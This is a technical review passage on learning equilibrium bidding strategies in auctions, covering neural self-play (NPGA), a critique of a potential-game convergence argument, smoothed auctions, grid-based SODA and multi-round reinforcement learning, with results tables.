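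The jump in the payoff does no harm here because the method compares averages over the whole batch. A copy that bids slightly more wins some auctions that the original narrowly lost, and those wins raise its score. One drawback is that, on average, the formula gives the gradient of a slightly blurred payoff, averaged over random changes to the weights. The method also takes a lot of computation. One update of one network requires about 8.4 million simulated auctions, which a single graphics card runs in a fraction of a second.

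Before self-play starts, Bichler and colleagues train each network for 500 steps to bid roughly its value. Without this pre-training, a network may begin with bids so low that neither it nor any of its copies ever wins, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Pre-training also gives every run a similar starting point, with bids well above the equilibrium in a first-price auction and almost exactly at it in a second-price auction. *Learning to Bid*, an earlier working paper by Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues, found that networks without pre-training still learned to bid truthfully in second-price auctions, but needed hundreds or thousands of iterations instead of a few.

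### Estimating the loss without a formula

A learned bid function is easy to check when theory gives the equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues run it in about four million auctions against rivals who use the equilibrium bids, and report how much less it earns than the equilibrium bid function would.

For most auctions with several items nobody has a formula. In that case they draw 4,096 values for a bidder and try 1,024 alternative bids at each value, spread evenly from zero to the highest possible value. Each alternative plays against 4,096 draws of the rivals' values, with the rivals bidding as they have learned to. The best alternative minus the learned bid is the possible gain at that value. Averaging over all values gives an estimated loss ℓ, and with an average payoff u the relative loss is

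$$1-\frac{u}{u+\ell}.$$

The procedure takes 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) simulated auctions in total. It uses only the final bid functions from the training run, so the check does not depend on how they were learned.

The loss is still an estimate. As *Learning to Bid* acknowledges, the best response may lie between the grid points, which makes the estimate too small. This problem is worst when a bidder submits several bids at once, because 1,024 alternatives spread evenly over four separate bids leave fewer than six levels for each. Sampling noise pushes the estimate up, since the best of 1,024 noisy averages tends to look better than it is. The average loss can also be small when the loss at particular values is large. For ten bidders with normally distributed values (mean 15, standard deviation 10), Heidekrüger and colleagues estimated an average loss of 0.012, but a loss of 2.17 at the worst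 value they sampled. An older method by Vitor Bosshard and colleagues gives a guaranteed upper bound on the loss at every value, but it needs much more computation and applies only to risk-neutral bidders with independent values.

### Results for a single item

The table gives the relative loss of the learned bid functions in first-price auctions after 20,000 iterations, measured against rivals who play the equilibrium. Risk-averse bidders have utility equal to the square root of their profit.

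| Values | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 5 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 10 | 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.34% | 0.84% |
| Uniform, risk-averse bidders | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.12% | 1.00% |
| Normal, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 0.15% | 0.37% | 1.29% | 3.14% |

With uniform values, the networks were close to equilibrium within a few hundred iterations. The normal distribution is harder because the simulation rarely samples its long tails and because low values hardly matter when there are more bidders. Among ten symmetric bidders, one with the median value wins only one auction in 512 on average, so its bids can drift far from equilibrium with little effect on its payoff. In the ten-bidder normal case, the root mean squared distance between the learned and equilibrium bids was 1.88.

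That case also shows that a run can look finished before it is. The bidders' payoffs against each other levelled off after about 10,000 iterations, but their payoffs against rivals playing the equilibrium kept improving until about 18,000.

Bichler and colleagues also tried auctions in which bidders do not know their own values. In one, three bidders compete in a second-price auction for an item worth the same to all of them. Each sees only a noisy estimate, drawn uniformly between zero and twice the true value. Winning suggests that the bidder's estimate was the highest, and so probably too high. The equilibrium bid for an estimate o is 2o/(2 + o), which is always below o. The networks came within 0.009 of this function and had no measurable loss, yet the grid procedure estimated a loss of 2.5%. Bidders earn almost nothing in this auction, so small sampling errors become large percentages.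 With ten bidders there is no formula for the equilibrium, and the estimated loss was 6.8% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points over ten runs, so it is unclear how good those bids are.

### Auctions with several items

The main test in the published paper is the local-local-global auction. A seller offers two items to two "local" bidders, who want one item each, and a "global" bidder, who wants only the pair. This is a simplified version of spectrum sales in which regional phone companies compete with a national one. The locals win if their two bids together beat the global bid, so each would like the other to pay more of the price. In equilibrium they may therefore bid too little and lose, even when the items are worth more to them in total than to the global bidder.

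Spectrum regulators often set prices in such auctions by "core-selecting" rules, which keep prices high enough that no losing group could offer the seller a better deal. For three of these rules, theorists have formulas for the equilibrium when the locals' values are correlated in a particular way. The learned bids had a loss of at most 0.1% and a distance of 0.011 to 0.021 from the equilibrium, on values up to 1 for the locals and 2 for the global bidder. There is no formula for first-price payments. Heidekrüger and colleagues estimated that, under first-price payments with independent values, a local bidder earning 0.149 on average could gain another 0.0009, about 0.6%, by bidding differently, and a global bidder earning 0.426 could gain 0.0016.

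They then tested a six-item auction with four local and two global bidders who each want either of two overlapping bundles. Under first-price rules, 81 minutes on one graphics card brought the average possible gain down to at most 0.0015, less than 1% of what the bidders earned. Bosshard and colleagues had needed 54,384 processor-core hours for the same auction, but their solution had a smaller possible gain at the worst value, 0.0037 against 0.0109 for NPGA.

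Auctions of several identical units gave the weakest results. With two units and two bidders, the first-price bids earned 2.1% less than the equilibrium payoff and were 0.077 away from the equilibrium bids. With four units and four bidders, the estimated loss averaged 7.2% over ten runs. Bichler and colleagues report that figure in their table of results, but their main text puts the loss below 1%. The true loss could be higher than 7.2%, because the grid is coarse for four bids.

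The four-unit auction with VCG payments, mentioned earlier, had the opposite problem, with a small loss but bids far from truthful. The bid for the last unit matters very little. A truthful bidder wins all four units only if it holds the four highest of sixteen values, which happens once in 1,820 auctions on average. The last unit then adds a profit of about 0.06, which averages out to about 0.00003 per auction.

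In auctions with several equilibria, the networks found the ones that favor the bidders. In a uniform-price auction of two units, both winners pay the highest losing bid. If two bidders each bid seriously for one unit and zero for the other, the highest losing bid is zero and both get a unit for free. Neither can gain by trying for both units, because the rival's serious bid would then set the price. In *Learning to Bid*, the networks cut their second bids to zero within about 100 iterations. Similarly, in a procurement auction where two suppliers can either split a contract at a high price or compete for all of it, the suppliers' strategies ended closer to the split in all 40 runs. The split is the equilibrium that pays them best. A seller or buyer who used such simulations to predict prices would want to know whether real bidders find these outcomes as reliably.

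### The potential-game argument

Bichler and colleagues knew that general theory gave no reason to expect these results, and they proposed an explanation. A game has an exact potential if there is a single function φ that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its strategy. Learners in such a game are in effect all trying to increase φ, and Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry proved that gradient play then reaches a local Nash equilibrium, where no small change of strategy helps anyone. Bichler and colleagues reason that when symmetric bidders share one network, only one bid function remains to be learned. They take the potential to be the payoff each bidder earns when all of them use that function. They conclude in Proposition 1 that NPGA with shared weights and suitable step sizes almost surely converges to an approximate local equilibrium in any symmetric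 auction with smooth expected payoffs. Heidekrüger (2022), in *Equilibrium Learning in Auction Markets*, a summary of his doctoral work, calls the idea "obvious in hindsight" and dates it to late 2020.

The one-number auction is a counterexample. Its supposed potential is (1 − a)/3, the payoff to each of two bidders who share the slope a. This is greatest at a = 0, but the equilibrium is at a = 1/2. Bidding zero is not an equilibrium, because against a rival who always bids zero, a tiny positive bid wins every auction and earns almost 1/2 on average instead of 1/3.

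In step 3 above, each perturbed copy plays against rivals whose weights stay fixed, so NPGA follows (1 − 2a)/(3a), the gradient from the first section, rather than the slope of the supposed potential. At a = 0.3 the gradient is +0.444 and the slope is −0.333, so they point in opposite directions.

The definition of a potential also does not apply here, because it concerns changes by one player alone, and bidders who must share a strategy cannot make such changes. Letting the bidders use different strategies and looking for another potential does not help either. Suppose bidder 1 starts with slope 0.3 and bidder 2 with slope 0.5. Bidder 1 moves to 0.4, then bidder 2 moves to 0.6, then bidder 1 returns to 0.3 and bidder 2 returns to 0.5. At each step, the payoff of the bidder who moves changes by +0.020, −0.026, −0.017 and +0.037 respectively. An exact potential would have to change by the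 same amounts and return to its starting value, but the changes add up to 0.014 rather than zero. So no exact potential exists, even in this very simple auction.

A weaker result holds when bidders share a single number, a. The function (ln a − 2a)/3 has the derivative (1 − 2a)/(3a), so it rises along the learning path and peaks at a = 1/2. But this function is not any bidder's payoff, and any continuous motion along a line has a function that rises along its path. For a network with 141 weights, there is in general no such function.

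What remains of the proposition is its second half, which concerns accuracy. Bichler and colleagues show that the perturbation formula is, on average, the exact gradient of the blurred payoff. They also show that if the networks sit at an equilibrium of the blurred game, their utility loss in the real auction is at most

$$Z\,(\delta + 2L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma),$$

where Z limits how fast a bidder's expected payoff can change with its bid, δ is the error with which the networks can imitate an arbitrary bid function, L limits how strongly bids react to the weights, d is the number of weights and σ is the size of the noise. This supports the statement that if NPGA settles at an equilibrium of the blurred game, the result is close to an equilibrium of the auction, at least locally. It gives no reason why NPGA should settle.

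The restriction to local equilibria may have mattered in one of Bichler and colleagues' own experiments. Two bidders compete for two units under first-price rules, and their values share a common component. When this component had a weight above 0.8, both bidders came to bid a small amount for one unit and zero for the other, and the seller's revenue collapsed. They interpret this as tacit collusion. In the extreme case, both bidders have identical values. If both bid a small amount s for one unit and zero for the other, each wins one unit. A bidder who raised both bids slightly above s would win both units and pay little more than s for the second, which is profitable whenever that unit is worth more than s. So the collusive bids are not an equilibrium in this case. But a learner that tries only small changes would find nothing to gain, because a slightly higher bid than zero still loses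 to the rival's s.

Before the potential argument, Heidekrüger and colleagues relied on monotonicity, the condition that, against any fixed rivals, the gradient of a bidder's expected payoff falls as its bid rises. They could not verify this analytically, but they sampled pairs of bids in every auction they studied and found no violation. The condition fails against some rivals that their samples may not have included. If a rival's bids are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5, the gradient for a bidder with value 1 rises from 0 at bids below 0.4 to 5 at a bid of 0.45. Heidekrüger calls monotonicity a strong assumption that does not hold for all auctions, but he conjectured that many auctions satisfy it on the part of the strategy space that matters. The later proof that the first-price auction is not monotone makes his conjecture harder to believe.

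In *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, Martin and Sandholm (2022) later cited Proposition 1 as covering most of their experiments. However, the proposition requires players to share a network, and their algorithm gives each player its own. Neither their experimental results nor those of Bichler and colleagues depend on the proposition.

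### Bidders who differ

If the potential argument explained convergence, one would expect problems when bidders cannot share a network. *Learning to Bid* includes two such cases, both first-price auctions between a weak and a strong bidder with separate networks.

In one case the weak bidder's values lie between 5 and 15 and the strong bidder's between 5 and 25. In equilibrium the weak bidder bids more than a strong bidder with the same value. After 20,000 iterations the learned strategies lost 0.7% and 0.3% against equilibrium rivals, so independent learning came about as close to equilibrium as symmetric self-play had in comparable auctions.

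In the other case the ranges do not overlap, since the weak bidder's values go up to 5 and the strong bidder's start at 6. Several equilibria exist if bidders may bid above their values, and the learned bids tended towards those with lower prices. The strong bidder lost only 0.6%, while the weak bidder lost about 19%. The weak bidder rarely wins, so its equilibrium payoff is just 0.033 and it gets few chances to learn. The same difficulty arose with low values among ten bidders and with the fourth unit in the VCG auction.

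The working paper also studies the type of auction that Cai and Papadimitriou proved hard, in which one bidder wants only a single item. The estimated loss was below 2.5% with up to three items and three bidders, though auctions that small are not ones where the hardness theorem matters.

### Smoothing the auction

The perturbation method plays every batch 64 times to get one gradient. Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023), in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*, made backpropagation usable instead by changing the auction. During training they treat the item as divisible and give bidder i the share

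$$\frac{e^{b_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/\lambda}},$$

where λ is a small number that sets the amount of smoothing. The bidder's payoff is its share times its value minus the price. With λ = 0.01, bids of 0.50 and 0.49 get 73% and 27% of the item, while a bid that is 0.05 too low gets less than 1%. A narrow loser now has a payoff that rises with its bid, and so backpropagation recovers the signal that it otherwise misses.

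Kohring and colleagues show that an ε-equilibrium of the smoothed auction is an approximate equilibrium of the real one, with an error of at most ε plus a term proportional to λ. For two bidders with uniform values and a rival who bids half its value, smoothing changes the average payoff by at most 3.4λ. With λ = 0.01 that is 0.034, a fifth of the equilibrium payoff, but the actual error was well below this bound. Making λ much smaller does not help, because the gradient then becomes very steep near the rival's bid and its estimate very noisy. The best results came from setting λ just under 0.01.

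The comparison below covers separate first-price auctions of one or eight items, with 2,000 training iterations and five runs per method. Bidders' values for the items add up, so each auction has the standard single-item equilibrium. REINFORCE, a standard method, randomizes the bids rather than the network's weights.

| Method | Distance to equilibrium bids, 1 item | Distance, 8 items | Worst-case loss, 8 items | Seconds per iteration, 8 items |
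|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPGA | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.127 | 0.206 |
| REINFORCE | 0.021 | 0.187 | 0.331 | 0.012 |
| Smoothed auction | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.012 |

The smoothed method is more than ten times faster than NPGA and about three times closer to the equilibrium with eight items. All three methods get worse as items are added. Three quite different ways of estimating the gradient lead to the same bids, at least with one item, which suggests that NPGA's success does not come from a peculiarity of its random perturbations. Kohring and colleagues prove that the smoothed auction approximates the real one well, but they prove nothing about convergence and rely on experiments for the rest.

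### Networks that randomize

All the networks so far return one bid for each value, but some auctions have no equilibrium in which bidders do this. If everyone knows what the item is worth and every bidder pays its bid even if it loses, a predictable bidder is easy to beat, so the bidders have to randomize. Martin and Sandholm therefore feed the network random numbers along with the value, which it can learn to turn into whatever distribution of bids earns the most. They estimate gradients by perturbing the weights, as NPGA does, but compare only two perturbed versions of the network per step and take a very large number of tiny steps.

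They tested the all-pay auction just described, a first-price auction in which one bidder is better informed than the other, and the chopstick auction. In the chopstick auction, two bidders submit separate sealed bids for three chopsticks. One chopstick is worth nothing, two are worth a dollar, and the third adds nothing. In the known equilibrium, each bidder picks its three bids at random from the surface of a tetrahedron whose corners, in cents, are (0, 0, 0), (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50). Networks without random input did badly in these auctions because they could not randomize their bids. Networks with random input came close to equilibrium. For the chopstick auction, two random numbers per auction were enough, which matches the two dimensions of the surface.

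Martin and Sandholm also found a practical flaw in the original design of NPGA. Its last layer turns negative outputs into zero, so a network whose initial outputs are all negative bids zero at every value and gets no signal to learn from. They took the absolute value instead, so pre-training is no longer needed to avoid this problem.

Plain simultaneous gradient ascent was sufficient in all of Martin and Sandholm's games, and more elaborate update rules brought no improvement. This is harder to reconcile with theory than the success in ordinary first-price auctions, because equilibria in which players randomize are almost never stable under the usual learning rules in finite games. That theorem does not apply directly here, since the games have continuous bids and the players adjust network weights rather than probabilities. In one of the other games, in which two players divide a budget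 over three battlefields, the possible gain from deviating rose slightly again after 100 million steps. Martin and Sandholm attribute this to noise in the training.

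## Gradient learning on a grid of values and bids

In *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, Bichler and colleagues put values and bids on a finite grid, usually with 64 evenly spaced levels of each, and every bidder learns how often to make each bid at each value. They call the method Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging (SODA), after the update rule they use most. On the grid, a bidder's payoff is linear in its own strategy, whereas with a neural network it depends in a complicated way on the 141 weights that store the bid function. A short calculation therefore gives the utility loss, which the neural method has to estimate from billions of simulated auctions. The grid also makes it easy to swap one learning rule for another in the same auction.

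### A strategy as a matrix

With K values and L bids, a strategy is a matrix s with K rows and L columns. The entry sₖₗ is the probability that the bidder draws value vₖ and then bids bₗ. Row k must sum to fₖ, the prior probability of vₖ, because a bidder chooses its bids but not its values. Economists call this joint distribution over values and bids a distributional strategy. An ordinary bid function puts all the probability in each row on one bid. A matrix can also represent random bids or a bid function with jumps, so the experimenter does not have to guess the shape of the equilibrium.

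The bidder's average payoff is

$$\tilde u(s) = \sum_{k,l} s_{kl}\,c_{kl}, \qquad c_{kl} = (v_k-b_l)\cdot P(b_l \text{ wins}).$$

This c is for a first-price auction with independent values. Other auctions have a different c, but it always depends on the rivals' matrices and not on the bidder's own, so the payoff is linear in s and c is its gradient. The jump in payoff that makes backpropagation fail is not a problem here, because the bidder changes only the probabilities of fixed bids.

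Finding the best response means maximizing a linear function under linear constraints: no entry may be negative, and each row must add up to fₖ. This is a linear program, and an easy one, because the rows do not affect each other. In each row the bidder puts the whole probability fₖ on the bid with the largest c. The utility loss is then

$$\ell = \sum_k f_k \max_l c_{kl} \;-\; \sum_{k,l} s_{kl}\,c_{kl},$$

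which is exact for the auction on the grid. Linearity also removes the worry about local equilibria that hung over the neural method. If no small change to the matrix helps, no large change helps either.

The program needs the prior and the rivals' current matrices to compute c. A real bidder sees only the results of its own auctions, so it would have to estimate c from them. SODA is therefore better understood as a way to compute equilibria than as a model of how bidders learn in a market.

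### One update on a three-by-three grid

The version of SODA with an entropic regularizer applies the multiplicative-weights rule separately at each value, so that every row keeps its required total:

$$s_{kl}^{\text{new}} = f_k\,\frac{s_{kl}\,e^{\eta c_{kl}}}{\sum_{m} s_{km}\,e^{\eta c_{km}}}.$$

The number η is the step size.

Suppose two bidders have values of 0, 0.4 or 0.8, each with probability 1/3, and may bid 0, 0.2 or 0.4. If they tie, nobody wins, as in Bichler and colleagues' work. Both start by choosing each bid a third of the time at every value, so all nine entries of the matrix are 1/9. A bid of 0 never wins, a bid of 0.2 wins a third of the time and a bid of 0.4 wins two thirds of the time. A bidder with value 0.8 earns 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 on average from bidding 0.2, and 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.267 from bidding 0.4. With η = 5, the factors e^(ηc) for the three bids are 1, 2.72 and 3.79.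 After rescaling, the bidder makes these bids with probabilities 0.13, 0.36 and 0.51.

| Value | Average payoff of bids 0, 0.2, 0.4 at the start | Bid probabilities after 1 update | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, −0.067, −0.267 | 0.51, 0.36, 0.13 | 0.96, 0.04, 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0, 0.067, 0 | 0.29, 0.41, 0.29 | 0.04, 0.93, 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0, 0.200, 0.267 | 0.13, 0.36, 0.51 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.97 |

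At the start, the bidder earns 0.022 on average, 80% less than the 0.111 its best response would earn. This loss falls to 49% after one update, 12% after five and 2.7% after ten. The probabilities concentrate on bids of half the value, which is also the equilibrium of the continuous auction with uniform values.

### From the grid back to the continuous auction

A solution on the grid is useful only if it also solves the original auction. Bichler and colleagues prove that it approximately does when there is a single item. Suppose the matrices form an ε-equilibrium on the grid. In the continuous auction, let each bidder round its value to a grid level and bid as its matrix prescribes. These strategies form an equilibrium up to an error of

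$$\varepsilon + O(\delta_b + \delta_v),$$

where δ_b and δ_v are the largest distances by which rounding can move a bid or a value. Halving the spacing of the grid halves the extra error.

The proof takes the best deviation in the continuous auction and rounds it to the grid. Where winning is profitable, it rounds the bid up, so the new bid still wins whenever the original did and costs at most one grid step more. A bidder who cannot gain much with grid bids therefore cannot gain much with any bid. For risk-neutral bidders in a first-price auction, the constants in the proof come to 4δ_b + 3δ_v. With 64 levels between 0 and 1, that is about 0.087, or half of what each of two bidders with uniform values earns in equilibrium. This guarantee is loose, and the losses in the experiments are far smaller.

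The theorem covers single-item first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, including those with correlated values or bidders who differ. It does not cover multi-item auctions or contests in which a lower bid can win. It bounds the loss but not the distance between bid functions. Some auctions have approximate equilibria on a grid but no equilibrium in the continuous version.

### A certificate that comes afterwards

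If a SODA run converges, it has found an equilibrium of the grid auction, as vanishing regret already implies. Bichler and colleagues take this result from *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016), which proves it for dual averaging in games where each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy. The result applies here because each bidder's payoff is linear in its own strategy, and therefore concave.

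The entropic rule shows why the limit must be an equilibrium if the matrices converge. When all the matrices approach fixed limits, so do the payoffs c. Suppose that, at some value, one bid earns 0.01 more than another in the limit. Each late update then multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about e^(0.01η). As long as the step sizes add up to infinity, this ratio grows without bound and the worse bid's probability goes to zero. Every bid that keeps positive probability in the limit must therefore be a best response. If a run converges to a single bid at each value, that bid function is an equilibrium on the grid.

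All of this holds only if the run converges, which the argument does not prove. Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove convergence for games that satisfy variational stability, which means roughly that the players' gradients point, on balance, towards the equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues show that the first-price auction on a grid fails this condition. In the continuous version, if two bidders each bid a quarter of their value, each earns 0.25 on average. A bidder who switches alone to the equilibrium bid of half its value earns only 0.229, so the gradient at that point leads away from the equilibrium.

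No finite run can prove that an infinite sequence converges, so in practice the evidence for an equilibrium comes mostly from the exact loss. Bichler and colleagues stop a run when every bidder's relative loss on the grid is below 0.01%. The current matrices are then almost an equilibrium, whether or not further updates would stay there. Checking the loss also makes up for a gap between their theorem and their experiments. They state the certificate for step sizes whose squares have a finite sum, but the steps in the experiments shrink in proportion to t^(−0.5) or t^(−0.05), which is too slow to meet that condition.

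### Experiments

Bichler and colleagues ran each experiment on a laptop processor for at most 1,000 iterations and repeated it ten times from random starting matrices. Random starts are a harder test than the pre-trained networks from which NPGA, the neural method, begins. Symmetric bidders share one matrix. As they had for NPGA, the researchers evaluated the learned bids by playing them against rivals who use the known equilibrium.

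The table compares one version of SODA, with a Euclidean regularizer, to NPGA, which ran for 15 minutes on each auction.

| Auction | SODA loss | SODA distance to equilibrium bids | SODA time | NPGA loss | NPGA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item of common value, three bidders | 0.3% | 0.019 | 14–16 min | 0.0% | 0.009 |
| One item, correlated signals, two bidders | 0.2% | 0.012 | 11–12 s | 0.2% | 0.018 |
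| Local-local-global, one core-selecting rule, correlation 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.016 | under 2 s | 0.0% | 0.016 |
| Split-award procurement, uniform costs | 0.9% | 0.015 | 2–3 min | 1.9% | 0.025 |

The grid method is about as accurate as the networks and usually much faster. The common-value auction is the exception for this version, but ordinary projected gradient ascent reached the same accuracy there in 7 to 9 seconds.

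In the local-local-global auction, Bichler and colleagues tested three core-selecting payment rules, each with three degrees of correlation between the local bidders' values. The local bidders lost at most 0.2% in all nine cases. Under first-price payments, a run reached a loss below 0.01% on the grid within 30 seconds.

In the split-award procurement auction, the learned bids again ended near the split that pays the suppliers best. When costs followed a truncated normal distribution, dual averaging and projected gradient ascent appeared to earn 6% to 9% more than the equilibrium strategy. No strategy can earn more than the equilibrium strategy against rivals who play an exact equilibrium, so either the benchmark or the measurement must be slightly inaccurate.

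Other experiments covered auctions with no known formula for the equilibrium, such as all-pay auctions with risk-averse bidders. Theorists had shown only that these bidders bid less than risk-neutral ones when their values are low and more when their values are high. The learned bids follow this pattern. The seller's revenue also rose with risk aversion in the experiments, which theorists had not been able to establish. In a first-price auction with risk-averse bidders, where a formula does exist, the loss was between 0.1% and 0.3% and each run took less than a second.

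In a Tullock contest, as in an all-pay auction, bidders pay whatever they bid, but a higher bid only improves the chance of winning. A bidder who spends b wins with probability bʳ divided by the sum of everyone's bʳ. Bichler and colleagues tested r = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, both with two symmetric bidders and with a weak bidder (values between 0 and 1) against a strong one (values between 1 and 2). All runs reached a loss below 0.01% on the grid, in under 0.1 seconds with symmetric bidders and under 2 seconds otherwise. For r = 1.5, nobody had proved that an equilibrium without randomizing exists. The discretization theorem does not cover these contests, so the results are evidence only about the game on the grid.

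The computation grows steeply with the number of bidders and items. In general, the program has to sum over K·Lⁿ combinations to compute a gradient for n bidders, which with 64 levels is about 262,000 for two bidders and 16.8 million for three. If the bidders are symmetric and have independent values, the program needs only the distribution of the highest rival bid, and Bichler and colleagues could solve single-item auctions with dozens of bidders in seconds. Auctions of several items are harder, because a bidder who submits four separate bids has 16.8 million possible combinations at every value. The grid therefore cannot replace the networks in large combinatorial auctions.

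### Different learning rules, similar bids

Bichler and colleagues also ran other learning rules on the same grids. Dual averaging adds up all past gradients and converts the sum into a valid matrix. Mirror ascent takes one gradient step from the current matrix and maps the result back to a valid matrix. It is projected gradient ascent with the Euclidean distance and identical to dual averaging with the entropic regularizer. The Frank-Wolfe rule computes the exact best response to the rivals' current matrices and moves a fraction 2/(1 + t) of the way towards it in round t. Fictitious play responds instead to the average of the rivals' past play.

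The last two rules are similar. In round t of fictitious play, the average moves about 1/t of the way towards the newest best response. When payoffs are linear, Frank-Wolfe does the same with steps about twice as large, which gives recent rounds more weight.

In single-item auctions with private values, all the rules ended close to the equilibrium. With risk-averse bidders, for instance, the distance to the equilibrium bids was 0.007 to 0.009 for the gradient rules and Frank-Wolfe and 0.013 for fictitious play. In the local-local-global auction, only fictitious play did not reach the 0.01% target within 1,000 iterations, although its losses against equilibrium rivals were at most 0.2%.

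The learning rules differed more clearly in two auctions. In the split-award auction with uniform costs, dual averaging lost 0.9% and projected gradient ascent 2.9%, but Frank-Wolfe lost 19% and fictitious play 18%. In the common-value auction, Frank-Wolfe and fictitious play had no measurable loss, yet their bids were 0.196 and 0.439 away from the equilibrium bids. Bichler and colleagues attribute the Frank-Wolfe error to bidders with low signals, whose bids hardly affect the average payoff. Their summary that every method converges is fair for most of the auctions, but it leaves out these exceptions.

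Such different rules are unlikely to agree by accident. Gradient ascent and the entropic rule both fail to settle in matching pennies, but here they settle from random starting points, so the cause probably lies in the payoffs of the auction more than in any one algorithm. However, symmetric bidders always shared a matrix, so the runs tested independent learning only in auctions with different kinds of bidders, such as the weak and strong contestants. Bichler and colleagues also used a rule under which nobody wins a tie, because it performed better than a random draw. This choice can matter, since Heymann (2026), in *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proves that fictitious play cycles in one small first-price auction when tied bidders split the item.

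### How the grid changes the equilibrium

Replacing continuous bids with a grid also changes the equilibria. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2020), in *The importance of being discrete*, derived them for uniform values when values and bids use the same evenly spaced levels. In a second-price auction, bidders still bid their value or, if ties do not win, possibly one step more. A first-price auction with two bidders and no winner in a tie has exactly two symmetric pure-strategy equilibria. Both bidders bid half their value v, rounded down to a grid level in one equilibrium and up in the other, so their bids are at most half a step from v/2.

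With three bidders and the same tie rule, no symmetric equilibrium without randomizing exists once there are more than a handful of levels. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon work upwards from zero, counting values and bids in grid steps. They show that in such an equilibrium a bidder with value 2 must bid 1 and a bidder with value 3 must bid 2, which leaves only 2 or 3 as the bid for value 4.

- If everyone with value 4 bids 2, such a bidder wins when both rivals have one of the three lowest values, and earns 2 × (3/S)² = 18/S². A bid of 3 would beat at least the five lowest values and earn 25/S² or more.
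- If everyone with value 4 bids 3, such a bidder earns 1 × (4/S)² = 16/S². A bid of 2 would earn 18/S².

Whichever of the two bids the others choose, the bidder prefers the one they did not choose. This also happens with any larger number of bidders, unless there are so many that competition pushes bids to one step below value.

Drawing a random winner among tied bidders does not always fix this. With two bidders and at least 11 levels, a symmetric equilibrium in which bidders do not randomize exists only if the number of levels is even. With three bidders, no such equilibrium exists when the top level, counted in steps from zero, is a multiple of three. A grid of 64 levels has a top level of 63, so neither tie rule gives such an equilibrium for three bidders with uniform values. All-pay auctions with at least 11 levels have no such equilibrium under either rule, for any number of bidders.

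Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon also searched small auctions by computer for equilibria in which bidders use different bid functions. Sometimes these exist and stay close to the continuous prediction, as in a first-price auction with three bidders where the number of levels is not a multiple of three. But for six of the seven auction types they searched, they found at least one example that has no equilibrium unless bidders randomize. Laboratory experimenters had generally overlooked this and compared human bids on a grid with an equilibrium that the actual game did not have.

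Because randomized equilibria are almost never stable under these rules, a run on such a grid may have no exact equilibrium at which it could settle. In the three-bidder example, however, the gains from switching are tiny when the grid is fine. With 1,000 levels, a bidder with value 4 gains 7/S², or seven millionths of a grid step, by raising its bid. Gains this small would not prevent a run from stopping at a loss of 0.01%. Bichler and colleagues also point out that their matrices allow random bids, so SODA can represent strategies that a single bid function cannot.

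A specially chosen grid avoids the problem. If nobody wins a tie and the only allowed bids are those that bidders with the grid values would make in the continuous equilibrium, then bidding as in the continuous auction is an exact equilibrium, provided the prior also shifts by one step. For n bidders with uniform values, this means spacing the values n units apart and the bids n − 1 units apart. The three-by-three example above is such a grid, with values 0.4 apart and bids 0.2 apart. The construction is fragile, since adding a bid of 0.1 to the example would destroy the equilibrium. A bidder with value 0.4 could then bid 0.1 instead of 0.2 and still beat every rival who bids 0.

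SODA uses evenly spaced grids, on which the continuous equilibrium bids may fall nearly on the allowed bids or between them. Bürgermeister and colleagues, who study projected gradient ascent on similar grids, warn that a result at one grid size can reflect this alignment. They therefore rely on how results change as the grid becomes finer.

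## Deep reinforcement learning in larger and multi-round auctions

In the auctions so far, each bidder acts once, but many sales run over several rounds, and bidders then have to plan ahead. Suppose a seller offers two identical items one after the other under second-price rules. Three bidders with uniform values between 0 and 1 each want one item, and the winner of the first item leaves. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone bids half their value in the first round and their full value in the second. A bidder with value v who narrowly loses the first item faces one remaining rival, whose value lies below v and averages v/2. The bidder can expect to pay v/2 in the second round, so they should not bid more than that in the first.

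In a multi-round auction, the right first-round bid depends on how rivals will bid in the second round, which they are still learning. A strategy must also specify a bid for every combination of value and history of earlier rounds. An early mistake changes what a bidder sees later, since one who bids too high in the first round wins too often and gets little practice at the second.

The result is also harder to check. In a one-round auction, an experimenter can try alternative bids for each value. Over several rounds, changing the first bid changes the situations a bidder faces later, so finding its best response is itself a learning problem. An imperfect search can miss profitable deviations, so the utility loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true loss.

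### Sequential sales and contests

In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Fabian Pieroth, Nils Kohring and Martin Bichler trained networks on such games with two reinforcement learning methods, which learn from the payoffs of the actions they try. In REINFORCE, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from which the bidder draws its bid, and training makes bids that earned high payoffs more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also limits how far one update can change the strategy, and adds a second network that estimates the expected payoff in each situation. Both methods were designed for a single learner in a stable environment.

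To check the results, Pieroth and colleagues built a verifier that searches for a best response as follows:

1. Put the bidder's information and its possible bids on a grid, usually with 64 levels.
2. Simulate about two million games in which the rivals bid as they have learned to. In every round, let the bidder try every bid on the grid.
3. For the last round, pick the bid with the highest average payoff in each situation the bidder can distinguish.
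4. Go back one round and pick the best bids there, given the choices already made for later. Repeat until the first round.
5. Subtract the payoff of the learned strategy from the payoff of the strategy found in this way.

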